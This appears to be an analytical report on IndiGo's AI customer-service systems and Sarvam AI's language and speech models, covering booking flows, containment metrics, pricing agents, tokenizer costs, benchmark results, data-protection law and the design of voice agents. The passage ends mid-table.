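Suppose a passenger in Madurai sends a Tamil voice note asking for a ticket to Delhi next Friday. IndiGo has not published a technical description of what happens next, but its *6E Rewards* lists the steps for customers who pay partly with reward points, and an ordinary booking presumably works in much the same way.

1. The passenger messages IndiGo's WhatsApp number, and 6Eskai detects the phone number the message came from.
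2. Software converts the recording into a request that the language model can use.
3. The system works out the airports and the date, so "next Friday" becomes a day in the calendar. Channel IAM, a business news site, reports that Riafy drew on data from 75 million users for this step.
4. Google's Gemini model plans the search and calls other software to carry it out, as Google Cloud describes in its account of Riafy's platform. For an IndiGo booking, that must include the airline's reservation system.
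5. The passenger picks a flight and gives the travellers' details.
6. 6Eskai sends a link, and the passenger pays.
7. IndiGo sends the booking reference by WhatsApp and email.

The software is most likely to go wrong in the second and third steps, for example by mishearing a city, but the passenger has a chance to catch errors by reading the flight details before paying. A voice note is also easier to handle than a telephone call because the recording is complete before the software starts, nobody interrupts, and a pause of a few seconds does no harm.

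Riafy found that assistants which did well in demonstrations became inconsistent with real customers and broke the client's business rules, a problem it calls the "outlier gap". Google Cloud reports that the platform now handles sudden eightfold increases in traffic and processes requests in under a second. These figures don't measure how often the assistant books the wrong flight, which an airline would also want to know.

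### What the published results measure

6Eskai handles more than 92% of customer queries without staff and has generated over $12 million in revenue, according to Microsoft's *Giving Wings to India’s Future with AI-Driven Customer Experience at Scale*. Google Cloud credits the WhatsApp version with more than a million boarding passes and more than ₹60 crore ($7.2 million) of "new revenue" from bookings, upgrades and extras.

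Both revenue figures can be right. Google's conversion implies about 83 rupees to the dollar, roughly the 2024 rate, so its total may cover only the first months of the WhatsApp service. Microsoft describes events in 2025, so its larger total is probably later. Microsoft's total may also include WhatsApp sales, so adding the two could count the same tickets twice. If it does include them, and both totals end on the same date, the website and app brought in about $4.8 million. Even $12 million is less than IndiGo's revenue for half a day.

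IndiGo told investors in its *Company Presentation* (2026) that 6Eskai had handled more than 17 million interactions with a "containment rate" of about 92%. Containment normally means that the conversation ended without passing to a human agent, so the rate includes passengers who believed a wrong answer or gave up and telephoned, as well as those who got the right answer. Microsoft's 97% "success rate" for Air India's assistant has the same problem, because Microsoft explains it by saying that only 3% of queries go to a human.

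At 92%, 6Eskai contained about 15.6 million of the 17 million interactions. If 5% of those ended with a wrong or useless answer, the containment rate would still be 92% despite 780,000 failures. A better measure would be how many passengers contact the airline again about the same problem within a few days. IndiGo may already have the data for this, because Salesforce's *IndiGo automates service, closes more than 1.2 million cases per month* describes software that shows the airline's agents which channels a customer has used and whether anyone resolved the query.

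The average rate also shows little about how 6Eskai coped with the mass cancellations of December 2025, because it mixes that week's requests for refunds and new flights with millions of routine ones. IndiGo's *Business Responsibility and Sustainability Report* (2026) lists 44,729 complaints made through India's aviation regulator in the year to March 2026, up from 1,803 the year before. The cancellations almost certainly caused most of the increase, and there is no reason to blame the chatbot.

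Neither company shows how much of the revenue is additional. A passenger who buys a ticket on WhatsApp might otherwise have bought it on IndiGo's website, so the airline would gain a convenient sales channel but no extra sale. Google's claim of "new revenue" is more plausible in smaller cities, where Google says 6Eskai is often a customer's only digital contact with the airline. IndiGo has not published a test of this, which it could run by promoting WhatsApp booking in some cities but not in others and comparing total sales.

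### The version for employees

IndiGo has extended 6Eskai to its own staff, who can ask it about personnel matters, courses at the airline's iFly training centre, airport operations and the work of the operations control centre. Staff at the control centre monitor the day's flights and decide how to handle delays. A new check-in agent, for instance, might ask 6Eskai which form a passenger with a wheelchair battery must complete.

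Microsoft says the employee version has simplified work and raised productivity, but doesn't give the number of users or hours saved. It also doesn't explain whether the assistant can make changes or only find information. The airline would need much stronger evidence before letting the assistant act in the control centre, because a wrong instruction there could delay several flights, whereas a wrong answer about annual leave only means somebody has to send an email.

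6Eskai therefore already has some part in all three areas of IndiGo's joint work with Sarvam.

### The agents that price seats, meals and upgrades

In 2025 IndiGo began using a team of AI agents to bundle and price ancillaries for customers who book directly with the airline. Ancillaries are the extras sold with a ticket, such as a chosen seat, a meal or more baggage. The agents draw on customer data, past bookings and live sales information.

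Microsoft says the agents sort customers into groups and forecast demand, then use the results to choose a bundle and set its price. A family might see adjacent seats with meals, while someone on a day trip might see a front-row seat and no baggage. The agents also run A/B tests, which show different offers to different groups of customers and compare what each group buys. Microsoft doesn't say whether a separate agent does each task.

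Similar agents offer upgrades to Stretch, IndiGo's business cabin. They use the customer's profile, the booking, earlier purchases and how full the flight is. The airline had more than 2,800 business seats a day in March 2026 and expects over 4,300 a year later. A cheap late upgrade can earn money from a seat that would otherwise fly empty, but regular passengers may learn to buy an economy ticket and wait for the offer. An agent that counts only upgrade sales would leave out the full business fares lost this way.

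A second version of the system cut "execution time" from 12 seconds to under five and doubled "agent capacity", though Microsoft doesn't define either term. If execution time is how long the agents take to produce an offer, the cut is useful because many customers would click past the page within 12 seconds. Five seconds is still a noticeable wait, so IndiGo may prepare offers while customers type their names.

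Microsoft says the personalised offers have increased ancillary revenue, and Neetan Chopra, IndiGo's digital chief, called the results "very encouraging", but neither gives a figure. IndiGo reports that ancillary revenue per passenger rose 30% in five years, but most of those years came before the agents, and the airline also changed how it sold seats and excess baggage. The A/B tests could isolate the agents' effect, so IndiGo probably has a good estimate that it has not published.

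### Lab37 and the new head of AI

IndiGo develops many of these agents with Microsoft's engineers at Lab37, its innovation lab. In a 2024 interview with Franko in *Airline Leaders Interview Series*, Chopra said the lab had been told to work only on AI for 12 months. Another team was meanwhile building a common data platform because, Chopra said, "you can't do AI without data." Chopra also described the software that airlines use for crew management, disruption and airport services as old and hard to use.

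Microsoft says IndiGo is expanding from 12 AI agents to more than 100, but gives no deadline and doesn't list the agents. The count means little by itself, since one agent might price thousands of seats a day while another fills in a form. A hundred agents would also be harder to coordinate. Unless they share live data, one could try to sell an upgrade on a flight the control centre has just cancelled.

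Jochen Hoesch, who had worked on AI for aviation operations at Airbus, became IndiGo's head of AI, data and analytics in 2026. Angel One's *IndiGo Brings in Ex-Airbus Executive Jochen Hoesch to Head AI, Data Strategy* (2026) reported the appointment in May and described the central data platform as still planned. Chopra's team had begun work on such a platform two years earlier, so it has probably taken longer than the airline hoped. The platform matters for Sarvam too, because even an excellent model will give poor answers without current flight and booking information.

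### Where another supplier could fit

IndiGo has not said which of these systems Sarvam will extend or replace, so any account of its role is inference.

Telephone service looks like Sarvam's best opportunity at IndiGo. According to IndiGo's instructions for booking by phone, a human agent creates the booking and then transfers the caller to an automated system to pay by keypad. The airline's calls numbered more than 685,000 a month, according to older Salesforce figures. 6Eskai already handles voice notes, but they are easier than phone calls, so that experience helps only a little. Sarvam already sells automated telephone agents to other large organisations.

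Another candidate would be AIONOS, a subsidiary of IndiGo's parent group InterGlobe. AIONOS is supplying AI that answers passengers by voice and chat at Adani's airports, according to Construction World's *Adani Airports Partners With AIONOS for AI Passenger Support*, and IndiGo could ask it to do the same work.

Sarvam's support for 22 Indian languages is an uncertain advantage. 6Eskai launched with ten languages on IndiGo's website and three on WhatsApp, but Riafy's platform could handle 11 Indian languages in 2024, so IndiGo chose to start with fewer than were available. The harder problem may be getting the assistant to understand each language well enough to be trusted with a booking. Sarvam would be useful if it made fewer mistakes with regional accents or sentences that mix Hindi and English. It might also help some of the roughly 26,000 people at Agile, IndiGo's ground-handling company,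 who may prefer to ask about a procedure in their first language.

Lower prices would matter little for written chat. If Sarvam saved IndiGo one rupee on each of 6Eskai's 17 million interactions, the total would be ₹1.7 crore, or about ten minutes of the airline's revenue. The savings could be much larger on phone calls, where AI would take over work that people now do. Storing data in India is also a weak reason to switch, since Riafy can already run Google's models from data centres there.

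Sarvam could still strengthen IndiGo's bargaining position when the airline renews its contracts with Microsoft and Google. A threat to switch is believable only if IndiGo can connect a different model to its booking system without rebuilding everything around it. That flexibility would also keep the airline from depending too heavily on Sarvam. But each new supplier adds another system to test and update. If IndiGo changes its refund rules and one system isn't updated, a passenger could hear one policy on the phone and read another on WhatsApp.

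## Sarvam's models and what its claim to be sovereign rests on

IndiGo already uses language models supplied by Microsoft and Google, so Sarvam has to offer something those companies don't. It promises models that handle Indian languages better, cost less and stay under Indian control. An airline can measure quality and price in a trial, but control is harder to judge because it depends on the chips, the training data, the finished model and the servers. Sarvam relies on foreign companies for some of these.

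### Chips and data centres

Sarvam trained its two main language models in India on Nvidia's H100 chips, with a subsidy from the IndiaAI Mission, a ₹10,370 crore government programme. Nvidia says the Indian data-centre company Yotta hosted the chips. Pratyush Kumar put the total computing cost at about $20 million, or ₹190 crore, in Entrepreneur India's *Sarvam Unveils New AI Models, Hires Former xAI Researcher Devendra Chaplot*.

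The government's figure of ₹246.72 crore for its support to Sarvam looks too high compared with the ₹190 crore figure. The IndiaAI Mission takes 40% off the price of renting chips, so even if ₹190 crore was the bill after the discount, the subsidy would have been only about ₹127 crore. The government's figure probably includes later work, since S Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's IT ministry, said in webindia123's *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026) that the government is also supporting Sarvam's planned trillion-parameter model.

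The state may get shares in return. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reported that the government would use convertible instruments, which turn into shares later. At the August valuation, ₹246.72 crore would buy 1.7% of the company, so the government may be converting its support at the price other investors paid. It would then own more of Sarvam than IndiGo's fund probably does.

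By August 2026 Sarvam also had access to about 2,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and wanted 10,000, according to Dhruvaraj. It has a $1.5 billion data-centre partnership with HCLTech in the eastern state of Odisha.

### Inside Sarvam 105B

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In an ordinary model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. Sarvam 105B is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its parameters sit in many small networks, called experts, and only a few of them work on any one token. The model has 32 layers, and 31 of them contain 128 experts each. A technical post by NVIDIA describes the design, and a token passes through one of these layers as follows:

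1. The attention step combines the token with information from the earlier text, so that "change" means one thing after "flight" and another after "cash".
2. A small network, the router, gives each of the 128 experts a score for this token.
3. The eight experts with the highest scores process the token. A shared expert, which handles every token, does so too.
4. The layer combines the results and passes them to the next layer, where another router chooses among another 128 experts.

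The model runs eight of 128 experts, or about 6%, for each token. It uses a larger share of its parameters, roughly 10.3 billion of 105 billion, or about a tenth, because the attention steps and shared experts run every time.

Nobody assigns subjects to the experts, so there is no reason to expect one for refunds. Training can also go wrong if the router keeps sending text to the same few experts, because the others then get very little training. Sarvam's engineers scored each expert separately and added a correction that spreads the work more evenly, according to the company's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*.

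The design reduces computation but not memory use, because the next token might require any of the experts and the computer has to keep them all loaded. Kanchwala reports in *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* that a compressed version of the latest model takes up 65 gigabytes and fits on a single Nvidia card with 96 gigabytes of memory. IndiGo could therefore run it in its own data centre, which might suit an assistant that searches confidential manuals.

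### Two models with different jobs

| | Sarvam 30B | Sarvam 105B |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 32 billion | 106 billion |
| Parameters active per token | about 2.4 billion | about 10.3 billion |
| Experts chosen in each layer | 6 of 128 | 8 of 128 |
| Training text | 16 trillion tokens | 12 trillion tokens |
| Main job | live conversation | reasoning and tasks with several steps |

The training text included code, web pages, mathematics, specialist material and text that Sarvam generated with other software. A large part of the multilingual text was in the ten most widely spoken Indian languages. Sarvam then trained both models on examples of good answers, including records of software agents using tools. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the models attempted tasks and received rewards for good results, such as code that ran correctly. Sarvam concentrated on tasks that the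 models only sometimes solved, because they learned most from those.

Practice with tools is probably the most useful part of this for an airline, because an agent must send correct instructions to a reservation system. Sarvam has not said that it trained either model on airline software.

Sarvam 30B has to be fast because it runs Samvaad, the company's platform for automated conversations. Sarvam aimed to produce the first token of a reply within one second for 95% of requests and each later token within 15 milliseconds. Engineers from Sarvam and Nvidia doubled the number of requests a chip could handle within those limits by rewriting software. They doubled it again by moving to Blackwell chips and compressing the model, and handling more requests per chip lowers the cost of each request.

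Sarvam now also offers a version of its larger model, 105B, for live dialogue, which answers without first writing out its reasoning, according to Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B*. This version would probably give better answers than 30B, but each token takes about four times as much computation.

### Why Indian languages cost more to process

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into fragments, called tokens, before a model processes it. Engineers build the tokenizer's list of possible tokens from the fragments that occur most often in a sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, a common word such as "flight" gets its own token, while Tamil words break into many pieces. *Vimanam*, a Tamil word for an aircraft, has seven characters in Tamil script, which computers normally store as 21 bytes. A tokenizer with no Tamil fragments on its list might need 21 tokens for the word, one for each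 byte.

Most tokenizers do better than that, but the gap can still be large. A sentence of 10 tokens in English may need 30 to 40 in an Indian language, according to Junior VC's *Can $1.5B Sarvam be India’s Intelligence Infrastructure?*. Suppose an airline's assistant gives a reply that takes 100 tokens in English and 350 in Tamil. At ₹25 per million tokens, a million such replies would cost ₹2,500 in English and ₹8,750 in Tamil, a difference IndiGo would hardly notice. The delay is more serious, because at 15 milliseconds per token the English reply takes 1.5 seconds and the Tamil one takes 5.25. A voice agent can hide some of the wait by starting to speak before the reply is complete.

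Sarvam designed its tokenizer for all 22 of India's officially recognised languages, which use 12 scripts. The company reports the largest token savings in less widely used languages such as Odia, Santali and Manipuri. Comparing prices per million tokens may therefore understate Sarvam's advantage, because a competitor with a less efficient tokenizer charges for more tokens in the same Tamil sentence.

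Sarvam's models also differ in how many languages they support. Its speech recognition covers 22 languages, but its documentation lists only ten Indian languages and English for the 105B model, about as many as 6Eskai had at its launch. In a product that uses both, the extra speech recognition languages are of little use if the 105B model can't handle them.

### How good the models are

Sarvam 105B scored higher than GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model of about the same size, on 13 of the 14 benchmarks that Sarvam published when it released the weights. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, ranked them the other way round in *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), with 18 points for Sarvam 105B and 23 for GLM-4.5-Air. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 33. Companies usually choose benchmarks on which their models do well, so the independent ranking is the better guide to general ability. Sarvam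 105B did beat GLM-4.5-Air on Artificial Analysis' separate index of agent tasks, by 25 to 21.

In the same tests, both Sarvam models often gave wrong answers to factual questions when they could have declined to answer, which is a weakness in customer service. An airline can reduce this risk by making the assistant look up each rule before it replies, but somebody still has to check that it does.

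Sarvam's results in Indian languages are much stronger. Its team wrote 110 prompts in English, translated them into 22 languages and had Google's Gemini 3 compare answers from different models. Sarvam 105B won 90% of the comparisons on average, and Sarvam 30B won 89%. However, the prompts covered general chat, science, mathematics and coding, and translated questions on subjects such as physics are not much like the complaints an airline receives about lost luggage.

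The Iris Lab's *The Indic model file* is closer to an airline's needs because it describes months of trials on real support conversations. The Sarvam model sounded warmer in Hinglish, the everyday mix of Hindi and English, than any leading model the company had tried, at about a thirtieth of the price. But its confidence scores for its own answers were useless, and it once gave a fluent but irrelevant reply a 0.9. An airline that relied on these scores to decide when to call in a human would miss many mistakes. Two of the three worst bugs came from the company's own instructions to the model, so customers may be able to fix some of the problems they blame on Sarvam themselves.

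Those trials took place before Sarvam's two releases of November 2026. Sarvam Prism is a decision model, which picks from a set of options rather than writing a reply. For example, it could sort messages into refunds, lost bags and complaints. According to webindia123's *Sarvam launches AI decision model with 44-millisecond response time* (2026), it responds in 44 milliseconds on a Blackwell chip. It scored highest of the 25 decision models with response times under 100 milliseconds that Sarvam tested.

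Prism's confidence scores also look more useful. When it was at least 90% confident, it was wrong in 2.2% of English cases and 4.4% of cases in Indian languages, even though Sarvam specialises in Indian languages. IndiGo could accept the 4.4% error rate for choosing which queue a message joins, but probably not for deciding who gets a refund.

On 22 November Sarvam released Sarvam-105B-1711, an update to its largest model that is better at following instructions and using tools. Its average over eight tests of conversational agents was 73.9, almost level with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from Google (74.0) and well ahead of GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI (66.3). Kanchwala took these averages from a post on X, and according to the model card, the results come from internal testing.

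Sarvam charges ₹25 per million output tokens, which is about $0.26 at about 95 rupees to the dollar. The post on X listed Google's price as $0.85, a little over three times as much. The post put the difference at more than five times because it converted Sarvam's price to $0.15. Sarvam's price is an introductory offer that runs only until the end of 2026.

Output is a small part of the cost because the model has to process its instructions, the relevant rules and the conversation so far each time an agent replies. The traffic that Sarvam and Nvidia used to tune the 30B model averaged 3,584 input tokens and 128 output tokens. At the 105B model's prices, which include ₹10 per million input tokens, a reply of that size costs about ₹0.04, and more than nine-tenths of that is for input. A conversation with 20 replies would cost less than one rupee, before any charge for speech. Sarvam cuts the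 input price to ₹0.25 per million tokens for text it has stored from an earlier request, which could save more than a lower output price would.

Sarvam places the updated model in the "Flash-Lite" class of small, cheap models, and it is far less capable than the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Most passengers' questions can be answered without a flagship model. A passenger asking when boarding closes, for example, needs a quick, correct answer in a familiar language. IndiGo would have better reason to pay for a stronger model when a request involves several bookings, conflicting rules and a cancelled flight.

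### Samvaad and tools for employees

Samvaad combines Sarvam's speech and language models so clients can run agents that talk to their customers. Sarvam also sends engineers to work with a client's staff, which should help at an airline with many old systems but makes each new client more expensive to serve. Indus, which runs on the 105B model, is an assistant for longer tasks such as research. Another model, Vision, reads documents in more than 22 languages, including handwriting. By August, Sarvam's document systems had digitised more than 35 million pages.

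Sarvam's closest published parallel to an employee tool is Samvaad, which SBI Life introduced for the 350,000 distributors who sell its policies, about 13 times the workforce of IndiGo's ground-handling company. Like a check-in agent looking up a baggage rule, a distributor may have to explain a policy while a customer waits.

SBI Life's deployment may show that a very large sales force can have access to Sarvam's software, but it is weak evidence that airline staff would work faster with it. Dhruvaraj reported that SBI Life was still deploying the product in August and did not explain what the distributors use it for. They might ask it questions, or Samvaad might only phone them with reminders. Sarvam has published no figures for time saved or wrong answers.

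### What a foreign supplier could take away

Sarvam AI describes its platform as "developed and operated entirely in India". The best support for this is that Sarvam trained its main models from scratch, whereas its earlier model, Sarvam-M, was adapted from one made by the French company Mistral. Training its own models made Sarvam more independent, and Business Today's *The Sarvam Moment* (2026) called the result "India's first sovereign model".

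Kumar exaggerated when he said at the February launch that everything Sarvam had built was "from scratch, with no data dependency" (Business Today, 2026). Sarvam took some of its training prompts from open datasets, and Nvidia lists its own Nemotron datasets among the tools Sarvam used. Sarvam also built the models with help from Nvidia's engineers and software. Its translation model is an adaptation of Google's Gemma 3, according to Google DeepMind's *Sarvam AI built a translation model with Gemma 3*.

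Sarvam can run its current models fairly independently, but it depends heavily on Nvidia's chips to build larger ones. If the United States stopped Nvidia from supplying India, Sarvam could keep running its current models on the chips already in Indian data centres. It would struggle, however, to get the thousands of extra chips it wants, and its trillion-parameter model could be delayed for years. Nvidia's 1.66% shareholding adds little to this dependence, since Sarvam would need its chips even if Nvidia owned no shares.

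Sarvam has also published its models' weights (their trained parameters) under a licence that lets anyone use and change them. CIOL reports that some observers doubt whether a model can be sovereign if people anywhere can download it. But independence does not require exclusive access, because a foreign company's copy does not stop an Indian company from using its own.

The models' licence may matter more to IndiGo than the label "sovereign". If Sarvam failed or raised its prices sharply, the airline could keep running the published models itself or hire another company to do so. IndiGo would still have to replace Samvaad, which the licence doesn't cover.

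### The "digital colony" and the Chinese models

Vivek Raghavan, Sarvam's other co-founder, made the political case for Indian models at the Bengaluru Tech Summit on 17 November. He argued that Indians' questions to foreign AI systems leave the country and that foreign companies use them to improve their models, which then attract more Indian users. "We are exporting data and importing intelligence," he said in Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026), comparing this to the colonial trade in which India exported cotton and imported cloth.

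The argument about data is stronger for people using free chatbots than for airlines, because the big American suppliers' business contracts normally bar them from training models on a client's data. Dependence on a foreign supplier is a better reason for concern, because a government can restrict access to a model at short notice, as the US did in June with its export order against Anthropic's models.

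That same week, Sarvam opened Token Factory, a service that runs models for other companies on chips in India. According to Bordoloi's *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models* (2026), Chinese laboratories had made six of the service's eight models, and Sarvam had made only one. Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026) described Sarvam as the "poster child" for India's AI ambitions, which helps to explain the online backlash.

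Some critics objected that public money was helping to sell Chinese technology. In Rediff's *Sarvam AI Co-Founder Counters Social Media Scrutiny On Token Factory* (2026), Kumar replied that the subsidy had gone to the cloud companies that supplied chips for training, and that Token Factory ran on chips Sarvam had obtained privately. Krishnan said that AI companies need revenue and that the government had found no misuse, though this finding rested partly on "what Sarvam has told us" and no public audit has settled the matter. Even if the chips are entirely separate, the subsidy freed some of Sarvam's own money for other uses.

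Bordoloi accepts some of the criticism but defends the service as a way to pay for research until Sarvam can build stronger models. That seems reasonable. Sarvam also admits, by its choice of models, that its own are not good enough for some customers.

Whether Token Factory contradicts Raghavan depends on what "sovereign" means. A Chinese model running on an Indian server does not send users' questions to China, so it avoids the export of data that Raghavan warned about. Krishnan said government departments use open-weight models for the same reason. But using a Chinese model does not teach Indian engineers how to build the next one, and India would still depend on Chinese laboratories to release it. A government trying to build a national industry has good reason to care about both. IndiGo mainly needs a model that works, a stable price and control over its data, which a foreign open-weight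 model could provide.

Token Factory might help IndiGo avoid depending on Sarvam's own models. It gives access to all the models through one interface, which follows OpenAI's format, according to Business Standard's *Explained* (2026). The airline could send the same 1,000 recorded questions to Sarvam 105B and a competing model and compare the answers without rebuilding its software.

Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, think people arguing over Chinese models are missing a larger policy failure. They cite ThePrint's finding that companies building foundation models had received about 83% of the IndiaAI Mission's ₹1,275 crore in computing subsidies, while researchers, students and fellows got 0.8%. In their view, India is backing a few champions without creating the many smaller companies that an AI industry needs, including ones that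 could check whether services such as Token Factory are secure.

### Passenger records and Indian law

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 allows companies to send personal data abroad unless the government restricts transfers to a particular country. The government can also order companies that handle large amounts of data or sensitive data, which it calls significant data fiduciaries, to keep certain kinds of data in India. Under the timetable published in November 2025, the Act's main duties take effect in May 2027.

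Keeping data with Sarvam in India would therefore protect IndiGo against a future restriction more than it would meet a current requirement. An airline that flies abroad must still send some passenger details to foreign border authorities.

The Act makes the company that decides why and how to use personal data responsible for it, even when a supplier processes it. If Sarvam handled passengers' calls for IndiGo and leaked the recordings, IndiGo would have to answer to the regulator. The maximum penalty for failing to take reasonable security precautions is ₹250 crore, roughly the airline's income for one day, though the damage to its reputation could cost more.

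Data can leak from a server in India as easily as from one abroad. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan report that criminals now sell prompts and answers stolen from companies that run AI models, at around $1,000 per terabyte, and that some of the files contain passwords and details of banks' internal networks. An airline's files would contain names, telephone numbers and booking references. At many airlines, a surname and a booking reference are enough to open and change a reservation. Removing these details before text reaches the model, and having Sarvam delete recordings quickly, would protect IndiGo more than the location of the server would.

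Recordings of real passengers, with their accents and background noise, would be valuable for improving Sarvam's own models and are probably part of what it hopes to gain from working with an airline. But consent under the Act covers only the purpose the company has specified. A passenger who rings to change a flight has not obviously agreed to help train a product that Sarvam will sell to others, so IndiGo would probably have to ask separately or make the recordings anonymous first. Neither company has said what their agreement allows.

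## Answering passengers' calls with voice agents

IndiGo and Sarvam have not announced a voice agent for passengers' calls, but Sarvam sells every model that one would need. If IndiGo cancelled an evening flight from Pune to Delhi, a passenger might call and ask, in Hindi mixed with English, for a seat the next morning or a refund. The agent would have to find the booking, check the rules and make the change, as an employee would.

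### One call about a cancelled flight

Many telephone agents are pipelines of three models. The first turns the caller's speech into text, the second uses that text to generate a reply or another action, and the third turns the reply into speech. Sarvam calls its speech-to-text model Saaras and its text-to-speech model Bulbul.

An ordinary phone line can introduce errors before any model runs, because it samples sound only 8,000 times a second, too few to carry the high frequencies that help to separate an "s" from an "f". The Press Information Bureau says Saaras accepts this kind of audio, as well as speech that mixes languages. Saaras also detects the language automatically and can transcribe while the passenger is still talking, according to its product listing on AWS, Amazon's cloud service.

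The system also has to judge when the passenger has finished speaking, usually by waiting for a short silence. A one-second wait adds a second to every exchange, but a much shorter one may cut off a passenger who pauses to look for a booking code.

The code is harder to transcribe than a sentence because a wrong letter can't be corrected from context. If Saaras got each of the six characters right 97% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get the whole code right only 83% of the time (0.97⁶). An airline can avoid many of these failures by looking up the caller's phone number first, as 6Eskai does on WhatsApp.

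The transcript then goes to a language model, which looks up the booking in the reservation system. The model can misinterpret even a perfect transcript. The Hindi word *kal* means both "yesterday" and "tomorrow", so a passenger who calls the day after a cancellation and asks about the *kal* flight could mean yesterday's cancelled flight or tomorrow's flight.

By default, Sarvam AI's 105B model writes out some reasoning before it answers. At 15 milliseconds per token, 200 tokens of reasoning would leave the passenger with three seconds of silence, and a slow reservation system could add several more. Developers often fill such gaps with a phrase like "let me check that".

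Once the model has found a morning flight, it should state the new time and ask the passenger to agree before sending the change. The worst error at this point is to tell the passenger that the flight has been changed when it hasn't. An airline can guard against this with ordinary software that blocks that message until the reservation system confirms the change.

Bulbul then reads out the reply. It speaks 11 Indian languages, but Saaras transcribes 22, so for about half of those 22 IndiGo would have to answer in another language or buy another voice. Bulbul can also mispronounce a flight number or a surname. It adds less delay if it starts reading the first sentence while the language model is still writing the second.

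Some calls need a person, for example when a family has several bookings and only one of them shows as cancelled. The agent should then pass on the transcript and a note of what it has tried, so the passenger doesn't have to start again. One company found a Sarvam model's confidence scores unreliable, so it is safer to trigger the handover on simple events, such as a second failed attempt at the booking code or a request for a human.

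Detecting the end of the passenger's sentence might take half a second. The language model may take up to another second to produce its first word, and the two speech models may add a few tenths of a second each. The total delay can reach about two seconds, even if the reservation system responds instantly. Newer speech-to-speech models can be faster because they process and produce audio without separate transcription. Google's Gemini 4 Live starts to reply in 0.39 seconds, according to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*. But a pipeline of separate models lets an airline replace one part without the others, and read the text at each stage to find out where a call went wrong.

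### SpiceJet's agent

SpiceJet's voice agent is the closest published case. It answers calls day and night in Hindi and English, according to Sarvam AI's *How SpiceJet automated customer support at scale with Sarvam*. SpiceJet added Sarvam's speech models, Saaras and Bulbul, to a voice system it already had. Sarvam does not name the language model the agent uses, so the case is evidence only about Sarvam's speech models.

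SpiceJet compared several suppliers and chose Sarvam for accuracy and cost. It wanted a voice agent that could reliably recognize Hindi and English in many regional accents and clearly pronounce terms such as "PNR", which airlines use for a booking code. It also needed to be able to afford hundreds of thousands of call minutes a month.

The agent handles booking details, flight status, refunds and baggage, and flights that SpiceJet delays, cancels or moves to an earlier time. An agent can handle all of these by looking up information, and Sarvam AI does not say that this one rebooks passengers. The passenger in Pune might therefore learn the refund rules from such an agent but still need a person to change the flight.

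Ankur Arora, who manages reservations at SpiceJet, said the agent handles "a good volume" of support conversations. Neither company has published the share of calls the agent resolves or how often it gives a wrong answer. The companies expect Saaras to process more than 269,000 minutes of conversation and Bulbul to speak more than 269 million characters. They do not state the period these forecasts cover, but SpiceJet's call volume suggests that the figures are monthly.

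The forecasts also seem inconsistent with each other. They imply 1,000 characters of speech per minute of conversation, but a person speaking English at 150 words a minute says only about 900 characters, including spaces. The agent would have to talk for nearly the whole call, leaving the passenger almost no time to explain the problem. Sarvam may have counted only the minutes in which passengers speak. More likely, given the matching digits, somebody multiplied the minutes by 1,000 to get the number of characters.

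Sarvam AI's *Pricing, Credits & Rate Limits* lists speech to text at ₹0.38 a minute and Bulbul v3 at ₹2.60 per 1,000 characters on its Business plan. If the forecasts are monthly, SpiceJet would pay about ₹8 lakh (₹800,000) a month at these prices, or nearly ₹1 crore (₹10 million) a year. That would make the contract small, at about 2% of Sarvam's revenue in the year to March 2026.

### How accurately Sarvam transcribes speech

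Researchers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate. They compare the software's transcript with a correct one and count the wrong words (S), the missing words (D) and the extra words (I). They then divide the total by the number of words the person spoke (N):

word error rate = (S + D + I) ÷ N

Suppose a passenger says "please move me to the six forty flight" and the transcript reads "please move me to six fourteen flight". One of the eight spoken words is missing and another is wrong, so the word error rate is 2 ÷ 8, or 25%. The measure counts both errors equally, although the missing "the" does no harm and "fourteen" could put the passenger on the wrong flight. The rate can exceed 100% if the software adds enough words that nobody said.

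Sarvam's best results come from a test of everyday conversation. In *Voice of India*, Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues (2026) tested 14 speech recognition systems on 536 hours of unscripted talk from 36,691 people in 15 languages. They chose speakers from 139 regional clusters in proportion to population and accepted more than one correct spelling of a word. They kept most of the recordings private, which makes it hard for companies to train their models on the test.

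Sarvam Audio had an error rate of 5.0% in Hindi, 14.2% in Tamil and 24.8% in Maithili. It had the lowest rate in 12 of the 15 languages according to the paper's table, though the paper's text gives the number as 13. Its lead over Google's Gemini 3 Pro was only one percentage point in Hindi and 1.5 points in Tamil. Three of the researchers behind the benchmark had earlier built another speech benchmark with Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar, although Sarvam is not one of the institutions behind this one.

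Error rates were higher on short utterances, which are common in calls to an airline. Amazon's error rate rose from about 10% on clips of more than five seconds to nearly 19% on clips of under two. Error rates were also high for people living outside their home region, and airline customers are unusually likely to be away from home when they call. The rates were 55% to 65% for Chhattisgarhi speakers in Tamil Nadu.

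Sarvam did much worse with farmers. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (Chandrashekar, Singh and Pedapudi, 2026) tested ten systems on 10,934 voice queries from farmers and agricultural advisers, often with other people talking in the background. Google's standard service had a lower error rate than Sarvam in Hindi (16.2% against 28.7%) and Telugu (33.2% against 46.5%). In Odia, Sarvam's error rate was within a percentage point of the best system's, while Google's was 70.7%.

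Chandrashekar and colleagues also calculated a weighted error rate in which a wrong crop or pest name counts four times as much as an ordinary word. On this measure, Sarvam's rate rose to 43.3% in Odia but fell to 32.5% in Telugu. IndiGo could weight city names, dates and booking codes in the same way, and the resulting score would be more useful than a general one.

Neither study identifies its Sarvam model as Saaras, the model SpiceJet uses. *SraVaani 1.0* (Pulikodan, Basu and colleagues, 2026) tested the third version of Saaras on eight public datasets.

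| Test | Sarvam model | Hindi | Telugu | Odia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday conversation (Bhogale and colleagues) | Sarvam Audio | 5.0% | 18.2% | 14.0% |
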